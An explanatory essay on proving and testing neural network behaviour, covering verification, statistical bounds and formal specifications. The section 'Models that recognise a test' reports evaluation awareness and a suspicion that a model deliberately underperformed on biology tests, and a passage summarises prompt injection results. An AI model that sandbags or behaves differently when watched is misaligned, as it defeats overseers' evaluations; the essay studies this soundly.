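# Verifiable computation for neural networks: proving that a model's behaviour meets a formal specification

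## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs, while a proof also covers inputs that nobody has run, often infinitely many of them. Most work so far has been on fairly small networks, such as image classifiers and controllers that help aircraft avoid collisions. Some researchers would like the same kind of guarantee for large language models, for which nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

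### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers (pixel values, sensor readings, codes for words) and returns another list. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine what it computes. The function consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each entry, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The standard choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry in a layer's output is called a neuron.

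Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives two networks small enough to work through by hand. Both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, pass them through three ReLU neurons and return one number. The first has tidy weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always come to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is the larger. So f returns the larger of its two inputs, and this short argument settles the matter for every pair of real numbers. The second network has the same shape and messier weights:

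g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

On (3, 2), g returns 3.049, on (4, 9) it returns 9.026, and on (4, 93) it returns 92.79. But on (−1, −2) it returns about 1.07, although the larger number is −1. Anyone who saw only the first three results would guess that g also returns approximately the larger number.

Large language models are functions too, with a more elaborate layout called the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of blocks then updates those vectors. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update in two steps, where H holds the vectors that enter a block:

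H′ = H + Attn(H), then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds in the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small layered network much like f and g that processes each token separately. After the last block, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Software outside the function picks one, appends it to the text and runs the function again.

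### The verification problem

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in one line. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs, decide whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

X and ψ together form the specification, an exact statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a given network meets the specification. It often does this by searching for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. The property is false if the verifier finds one, and proved if it can show that none exists. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, add a third outcome that users often get, "unknown".

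The messy network g gives an example of a proof. Let X be the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and let ψ say that the output is within 1 of the larger input. On this square the first neuron's sum is never negative, so only the other two ReLUs can switch off, and they never both do so except at (0, 0). That leaves three cases. Within each case g is a linear formula, so its largest error must be at a corner of the region that case covers. The largest error at any corner is 0.853, at (10, 0), where g returns 10.853, so the property holds at every point of the square. With a tolerance of 0.5 instead of 1, the property is false and (10, 0) is a counterexample. This proof is easy because g has only three neurons. A large network has far too many cases to list.

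A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. For instance, a sound verifier will never certify the false claim that g stays within 0.5 of the larger input on the square. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. The case analysis above is complete for networks built from ReLUs, although it can take impractically long. Faster methods usually give up completeness. Bound propagation, for example, computes a range for each neuron in turn, and in its simplest form it ignores how the neurons depend on one another. For g on the square, this means adding up the bounds as if all three neurons could reach their maximum at once, which gives an upper bound of about 20.8 on the output, while the true maximum is 10.853. A verifier that relied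 on this bound could not prove that g never exceeds 12, even though this is true, and would have to return "unknown". That result is due to the loose bound and is not evidence that the network violates the property.

### How much a property covers

Vorobyov and Ilyushin call local robustness the most widely studied property. It requires the network to give the same class to every input within a small distance ε of one correctly classified example x₀. The property is local because it concerns inputs near a single example. Singh and colleagues give the example of a network that must still return "car" when someone rotates a photograph of a car by up to a few degrees.

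A global property concerns the whole input space or distribution. For example, the network g never returns less than 0.07 on any pair of real numbers, because it multiplies its three ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, by positive weights. Global properties give stronger assurance, but they are hard to formulate for images and text, where, as Singh and colleagues note, a single input feature has no clear meaning. Local proofs do not easily combine into a global one. Proofs around a thousand test photographs do not cover photographs that resemble none of those thousand.

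There is also the question of whether the guarantee allows exceptions. A worst-case guarantee holds on every input it covers. An average-case guarantee puts a limit on how well or badly the network does overall when inputs come from a stated probability distribution. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for theorems of the second sort, which have the form

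E[score of f(x)] ≥ b,

where E is the average over the distribution and b is a number that the proof supplies. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

The network g shows how the two kinds of guarantee differ. It fails the worst-case requirement of staying within 0.5 of the larger input, because of (10, 0) and a thin sliver of nearby points that covers less than one per cent of the square. If inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the square, we can therefore prove that g meets the 0.5 tolerance more than 99 per cent of the time. This theorem is as certain as any other, but it is a weaker guarantee than the worst-case one. It would satisfy someone whose inputs really do arrive at random, but it gives little protection against an adversary who can search for the points where g fails.

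### Two meanings of "verifiable computation"

The discussion so far concerns whether a model's behaviour meets a specification, but cryptographers use "verifiable computation" to mean proving that a computation was carried out as claimed. Suppose a company runs a model on its own servers, and a customer wants evidence that the company used the promised model and not a cheaper one. The company can provide a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. The customer can check the proof without running the model and, under some schemes, without seeing the weights.

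Such a proof shows that y = f(x) for one x, but not that y is a good answer. Someone who ran g on (10, 0) could prove cryptographically that 10.853 is the correct output of those weights, even though 10.853 violates the 0.5 tolerance. The two kinds of proof can work together, since a theorem about a set of weights only helps if the company runs those weights, and a cryptographic proof can show that it did.

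### Written code and learned weights

Formal proofs have succeeded for ordinary software. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart), follows its abstract specification. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The proof ran to 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports a proof that the CompCert compiler preserves the meaning of the C programs it translates, so properties proved of the source code also hold for the compiled code.

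In these projects, the people writing the proof had the advantage that they could know what each part of the code was for. Klein and colleagues chose the kernel's design with verification in mind, and Leroy used the Coq proof assistant both to write the compiler and to prove it correct. Neural networks lack this advantage because nobody designs their weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the errors are small, and it leaves no record of what any of them does.

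Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network's weights implement. They look for circuits, parts of a network that they claim produce a particular behaviour, and try to work out what each part contributes. A researcher studying g might first conclude that the third neuron carries x₁ − x₂ when that difference is positive, that the second carries x₂, and that their sum is roughly the larger input. The first neuron has small weights and looks like leftover noise.

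That account is nearly right, but it wrongly treats the first neuron as noise. The second neuron also subtracts 0.084x₁ from the output, and the first adds back 0.0792x₁, so the two terms almost cancel. When x₂ is close to zero and x₁ is large, the second neuron switches off while the first keeps adding, and the surplus makes up most of the error at (10, 0). An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Without the first neuron, this one is not faithful at (10, 0), the point that determines the worst case.

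Explanations of large language models are usually less direct than this. Ladner and Althoff point out that researchers often derive them from a second network trained to reproduce part of the model with units that are easier to label. These explanations are reliable only to the extent that the second network matches the model.

Some researchers nevertheless think that proofs about large models will have to rely on an account of this kind. Gross and colleagues argue that verification at scale will need compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than running every input, and they propose to build them from knowledge of the algorithm that a particular model has learned. The tidy network f illustrates this, because anyone who sees why it works can prove it correct for all inputs in a sentence or two. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment,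 has a similar hope. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes how a deep enough understanding of a network would let people verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations they did not foresee. ARC doubts that strict proof can achieve this for large networks, and looks instead to a less strict kind of mathematical explanation.

The claim that understanding a network's weights can shorten a proof is weaker than the claim that proofs about large models are infeasible without such understanding. The stronger claim would be false if, for example, engineers could train large networks that purely mechanical verifiers can handle. The weaker claim is useful in practice only if researchers can explain the weights faithfully enough, because a proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out.

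## What can testing establish?

Testing a network means running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. Suppose the inputs are drawn at random from a distribution D, and let p be the probability that the output for such an input breaks the requirement. A test set gives an estimate of p, and statistical methods can bound the estimate's likely error.

If a model gets 9,900 of 10,000 test questions right, its observed failure rate is 1 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, then gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

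p ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of tests. At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) this comes to about 2.2 per cent. Unlike the average-case theorems that Gross and colleagues aim for, this guarantee can be wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal to certify AI systems for regulators with this inequality, points out that regulators would have to accept a chance δ that the true failure rate is above the certified one.

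### Tests that find no failure

Safety testers often see no failures at all, and for that case there is a much sharper bound. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

When p is ln(1/δ)/n or more, the right-hand side is at most δ. So a tester who runs n tests, sees no failure and concludes that

p < ln(1/δ)/n

has at most a chance δ of being misled, whatever p really is. The 95 per cent describes how reliable this method is. It is not the probability that the particular model is safe.

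Since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. It takes about 3,000 tests with no failures to bound the failure rate at one in a thousand, and about three billion to bound it at one in a billion. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29 for one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. By comparison, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes only 2.3 times as many tests.

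The messy network g from the previous section exceeds its 0.5 tolerance on 0.84 per cent of the square. If someone tests 100 random points, all of them will pass with a probability of 43 per cent. The tester could then correctly conclude that g fails on less than 3 per cent of the square, but would be wrong to conclude that g always stays within 0.5.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's estimate of a model's failure rate. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with either one harmful request in 100 or one in 200. If it complies with none of the 520, the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, which is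 hardly any evidence. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

The bound also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose a developer restarts the count after every failure, without changing the model, and stops at the first run of 3,000 clean tests. A model that fails twice in a thousand tests will produce such a run after about 200,000 tests on average, and the developer will then certify that its failure rate is at most one in a thousand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. This bound holds at every step simultaneously, so developers can check the results as they go and stop at any point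 without invalidating it.

### One failure in a billion

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Regulators require some aircraft systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also considered whether fixing bugs during testing would help. Extrapolating from data on one program, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed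 and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority output does not avoid the need for extensive testing. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Showing that three particular versions fail independently would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

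Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. Testing can justify even odds of a billion more failure-free hours only after the system has already run for a billion hours without failure. Anyone who is more confident than this needs reasons from outside the tests, such as knowledge of how the system works.

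How much testing can show depends on how often a system receives inputs and how quickly each one can be tested, so these figures do not set a fixed limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people had read their earlier paper as setting one. Butler and Finelli noted that testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input. Many neural networks are closer to this case than a flight controller is, because a tester can run copies in parallel. At a tenth of a second per test, three billion tests take nine and a half years on one machine and three and a half days on a thousand.

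Littlewood and Strigini argued that with that much computing, the weak point becomes the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. Nobody can read three billion answers from a language model, so another program has to grade them. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound on p doubles, and if it misses every failure of some kind, the tests give no bound on that kind. Li and colleagues extend their method to imperfect graders, but only by having a reliable judge check some of the outputs. A failure rate of one in a billion may also be too high, since a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an attempt to estimate how often rare failures occur from a network's structure instead, because sampling is so slow for them.

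### Whether the tests resemble real use

All of these bounds concern D, the distribution that the test inputs came from, so they apply in deployment only if the inputs there also come from D. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times p, so a known and moderate mismatch only weakens the bound. Li and colleagues also cover known differences of this sort. But users of a general-purpose language model make kinds of request that the test set lacked entirely, so no such c exists.

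Safety testers often depart from D on purpose. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, explains that the company built several test sets around cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such tests are useful for finding faults and comparing models, but they give poor estimates of p.

A lack of independence between tests is harder to notice. A set of 3,000 prompts might consist of 30 questions, each reworded 100 times. If the model handles every wording of a question in the same way, the set amounts to only 30 independent tests, and a run with no failures bounds the failure rate at one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

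An adversary who can choose the input to g will pick (10, 0), regardless of how likely that input is under the test distribution. Language models are exposed to a version of this problem through prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of such attacks. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario, and the estimated attack success rate was 8.5 per cent. The figures are not directly comparable because the two sets of attacks differ, but Gray Swan's test is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

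Adversarial testing can nevertheless provide strong evidence when the testers are good. Kaur imagines a team that would break 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If that team tries to break a model and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm would need roughly 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. However, a team's success rates on dangerous and safe models are hard to know, particularly for a new model that may have weaknesses nobody has looked for.

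### Models that recognise a test

The last assumption is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. This can be taken for granted with most software, but language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal values could separate test prompts from deployment prompts clearly better than chance.

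Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a growing problem in the most capable models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo judged that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and suspects that the awareness affected the scores. The new model did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements, and his best guess is that the model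 noticed the tests and held back. He infers this from conflicting results, and the tests may have measured different things.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in that model, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on their behaviour. Test results can also err in either direction, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

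OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra in place of the original model. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The improvement was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test. This offers some reassurance, but it cannot account for awareness that a model does not put into words.

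A model that can tell when it is being tested is still mathematically one fixed function, and evaluation awareness is a mismatch between test inputs and real ones. The mismatch is especially bad because the model's behaviour can depend on the features that distinguish the two. More tests of the same kind do not help. A proof avoids the problem if X, the set of inputs it covers, includes realistic inputs as well as inputs that look like tests, since the verifier analyses what the weights do on all of them.

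### Most inputs and every input

Testing needs no formal specification. Someone has to judge the outputs, but can do so case by case, without an exact definition of, say, harmful advice. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the model, so 3,000 tests without a failure support the same bound on the failure rate for g as for the largest language model. Testers can also run the whole deployed system, with its filters, tools and hardware, whereas Klein and colleagues had to assume that their compiler and hardware worked correctly. A single failed test can refute a universal claim, as (10, 0) does for g.

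If n tests on inputs drawn from D all pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, ψ(f(x)) holds for more than a fraction 1 − ln(1/δ)/n of inputs drawn from D. A proof establishes that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. The difference matters when a rare failure would cause serious harm. It also affects interpretability research, where a circuit can pass sampled tests but fail when a verifier checks the whole region.

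But a proof about every x in X is less informative when X is small. We can easily prove that g stays within 0.5 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. That region is one per cent of the original square and excludes the inputs where g fails. A thousand random tests on the full square would prove nothing about the points they missed, but they would have a 99.98 per cent chance of finding the failure.

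## What can be written as a formal specification?

A verifier needs an exact set of inputs X and an exact requirement ψ, and people have to supply both. This is fairly easy when a network's inputs and outputs are physical quantities. It is harder for images, and people have so far specified only narrow properties for language.

### Distances, angles and speeds

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks, totalling under 3 megabytes, that could replace it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these prototype networks.

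Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft in feet, the direction θ to that aircraft, its heading ψ (here an angle, not the output property), and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. Both angles are in radians, relative to the drone's heading. The network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen.

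Property 3 requires that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

A heading of about 3.14 radians means the other aircraft is flying straight at the drone. The formula is much narrower than the English sentence. It covers only fast aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart, so a proof of property 3 gives no assurance when they are 1,400 feet apart.

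Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tested it on. Five other properties also held wherever they were tested. Property 1 held on 41 networks, but verification timed out on four others, and it also timed out for property 7. The remaining two properties failed. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the property, because this behaviour is acceptable for networks strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Property 8 requires that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeats that advice or gives "clear of conflict". The counterexample showed a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

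These properties concern only the advice. Showing that aircraft following the advice do not collide also requires a model of how the aircraft move.

### Robustness and the standard format

Nobody can describe a cat or a handwritten 7 with five intervals. Local robustness avoids the need to. In symbols, if F_j(x) is the network's score for class j and c is the correct class of the example x₀, it requires that

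for every x whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, F_c(x) > F_j(x) for all j ≠ c.

A robustness specification needs only a labelled example and a number ε. The choice of ε is a matter of judgement, and the largest ε at which a network is robust varies from point to point. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for three of five points but found counterexamples at ε = 0.05 for the other two.

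Some other properties also avoid defining the right answer, by comparing two runs or two networks. A specification can require that a larger input never gives a smaller output, or that a compressed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original. The second requirement is useful to someone who already trusts the original, but a compressed network that meets it will also reproduce the original's faults.

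Verifiers accept such properties in a shared text format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for. To prove that the small network g from the first section never exceeds 12 on its square, we would ask for a point where it does:

```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
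(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 10.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 12.0))
```

This example uses version 2.0 of the format, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticised the first version because it had no formally defined meaning, could refer to only one network at a time and could not refer to hidden neurons. They also found that a one-line robustness formula grew to a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs. Version 2.0 has an exact grammar and semantics, and it allows several networks and hidden neurons in one query.

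Verification researchers have adopted it quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the field's 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Most of the benchmarks are still image classifiers and controllers. One, safeNLP, concerns language, and its network is a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

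### Data as the specification

A robustness proof takes a labelled example as correct and shows that the model gives the same label to every input within a small distance of it. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call this "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and argue that it overfits, because the proofs cover little beyond the neighbourhoods of known examples.

Their evidence comes from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They took a test image of a 1 and found the closest training image, which differed from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. But the network misclassified a copy of that training image with no pixel changed by more than 0.2, so any region a verifier can certify around the training image must end well short of the test image. They could verify none of the test images when they used neighbourhoods of training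 images as the specification.

They propose to describe a class by what happens inside the network. A ReLU neuron is active on an input if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. For each digit, they run the training images through the network and record which neurons are active on at least a fraction δ of them and which are active on at most 1 − δ. These two lists form the digit's activation pattern, and the pattern leaves all other neurons free. The property to prove is then

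for every x that follows the pattern for digit c, F_c(x) > F_j(x) for all j ≠ c.

On a network with four layers of 256 neurons and with δ = 0.99, they proved this for the digit 1 over the whole input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. With δ = 1 it would cover 99 per cent but admit counterexamples. The patterns can also be combined with ordinary robustness. On seven MNIST examples where the network was known not to be robust, adding the pattern as a condition let them prove robustness in six cases at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they succeeded in only three of seven cases at ε = 0.12.

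A pattern that constrains fewer neurons covers more inputs. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons from the patterns one at a time and kept each removal only if a verifier could still prove the property. For the digit 0, this took 751 calls to the verifier, shrank the pattern from 751 neurons to 480, and raised its coverage of the test images from 72 to 99 per cent. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but the network was too big for them to verify.

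These are large gains in coverage, but I would be cautious about calling such a pattern a definition of the digit, because it comes from the network under examination. The theorem shows that whenever these neurons behave in this way, the output is "1". It does not show that every image following the pattern looks like a 1, and some may be meaningless noise. We link the pattern to real digits because it fits the test images, which is evidence from sampling.

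### Pedestrians and honesty

Suppose we want to prove that a car's vision network detects every pedestrian. The output condition ψ is simply that the output must be "pedestrian". The input set X should contain every image that shows a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula over pixel values for that set. Engineers use a network for this task because they cannot write the rule down, and Geng and colleagues remark that writing such a specification by hand would be no easier than programming a solution to the original problem.

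Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A sensible specification would cover only realistic inputs, since most possible arrays of pixels look like static and a network will never receive them in use. But the set of realistic inputs usually has no exact definition either.

Honesty is even harder to specify than whether an image shows a pedestrian, which people can at least agree on by looking. The sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed" can be a true report from a model that ran the tests or a lie from one that never did. The tokens are the same in both cases, so no formula over the response's tokens can tell them apart. VNN-LIB 2.0 would allow a specification to compare the response with hidden neurons, but someone would first have to identify which neurons, if any, encode what the model takes to be true.

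### Writing the specification in human terms

Some of the difficulty is only translation. Engineers may know what they want in metres and seconds, but a network usually takes rescaled numbers without units. This creates a mismatch between proofs about the network and proofs about the rest of the program. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls this mismatch the embedding gap and describes a programming language, also called Vehicle, for closing it.

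Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's sideways position and adjusts its sideways speed. The car should never leave the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. From a model of the car and the wind, they proved that this follows if the network meets one condition. Whenever both measurements p_now and p_before are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

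|f(p_now, p_before) + 2·p_now − p_before| < 1.25.

An engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can read and check this. The network, however, receives each position p as x = (p + 4)/8. Vehicle therefore translates the condition into two searches for a counterexample. In both, x_now and x_before lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One search looks for a point where

16·x_now − 8·x_before + y ≤ 2.75,

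where y is the network's output, and the other for a point where the same sum is at least 5.25. Vehicle also turns the specification into a training objective for the network and into code for a proof assistant, where it joins the proof about the car. Without such a tool, engineers write the specification separately for each program and have to trust that the versions agree.

This removes a source of error, and the road example shows how to derive a network's specification from a goal that people care about. But the approach only works for quantities that someone can already define. For example, Vehicle can translate metres into network inputs, but its user would still have to define "pedestrian".

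### Letting another network supply the meaning

If no formula for a concept exists, another network can stand in for one. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generator network, which takes a distance and four random numbers and produces an image of a vehicle ahead at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the pair as a single network and tries to prove that, for a small range of input distances, the estimate always falls within a slightly larger range.

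Such a proof shows that the two networks agree. It would still hold if the generator drew every vehicle too close and the judge had learned to misread the images in the same way. To conclude that the images show vehicles at the right distance, we need separate evidence that the judge is accurate. Accuracy on the judge's own test set is not enough, because the generator may produce images unlike any in that set.

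A generator can also define the inputs. In another benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator in front of the network turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, into an image. The specification can then refer to position and heading, as in ACAS Xu. The proof covers every image the generator produces for those values, but a real camera may produce others.

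Average-case guarantees, such as the theorems that Gross and colleagues aim for, tolerate some errors and some odd inputs, but they still need a computable score and an exactly stated input distribution. Both are easy to specify for a task like finding the largest of several numbers. For photographs of streets, the only exact distribution available is usually a finite collection of labelled images, and anyone can find the average score on those by running the network.

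### Rules that a program can check

For language models, researchers have made the most progress with properties that a program can check from the response alone, such as whether the response is valid code or contains an email address from a given list.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, built a verifier for such properties. Because software usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, one prompt can lead to many responses. BEAVER takes a single prompt and a checking program Φ, and computes limits on

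P = the total probability of all responses that pass Φ.

The verifier builds a tree of partial responses. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished branch and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When it reaches a complete response, it runs Φ to check it. Suppose the responses that have passed so far have a total probability of 0.6, and those that have failed have a total of 0.15. Then P, the probability that a response passes, must lie between 0.6 and 0.85, whatever the unexplored branches contain. Bounds calculated this way hold at every step, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier of this kind can resolve all partial responses above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

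They tested five open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. For privacy, a response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from Enron's published emails. For secure code, it fails if it matches a set of patterns for insecure C and C++. For toxicity, it fails if the Detoxify classifier scores it 0.5 or higher. They call a prompt risky if P is certainly below 0.9 and safe if it is certainly at least 0.9.

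On the code task, BEAVER certified Llama-3.3-70B as risky on 155 prompts and safe on 25, and left 120 undecided. A verifier that used random sampling, with the same limit on model runs, certified 130 as risky and 21 as safe. The gap was larger for toxicity, where BEAVER certified Gemma-3-12B as risky on 281 prompts and sampling did so on only 52. Each prompt took about two minutes.

These proofs about large models are impressive, but each covers a single prompt rather than a whole set of inputs, which is much less than the word "verifier" may suggest. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues went back to statistics. They drew their 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial ones, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the privacy collection is risky for each of the five models.

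The responses were also short, at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, because the tree grows rapidly with length. Even so, the limits on P were often wide. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, they averaged 0.03 and 0.32, leaving 29 per cent of the probability unresolved. A prompt that counts as safe may still fail one time in ten. The method can therefore show that a model often misbehaves, but it is far too imprecise to rule out rare failures.

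The guarantees also depend on Φ. The toxicity results are exact statements about Detoxify's scores, so they have the same weakness as the generator and its judge. The address list doesn't have this weakness, but a response that writes an address with "at" and "dot" spelled out would pass. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the checker, and point out that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same checkers.

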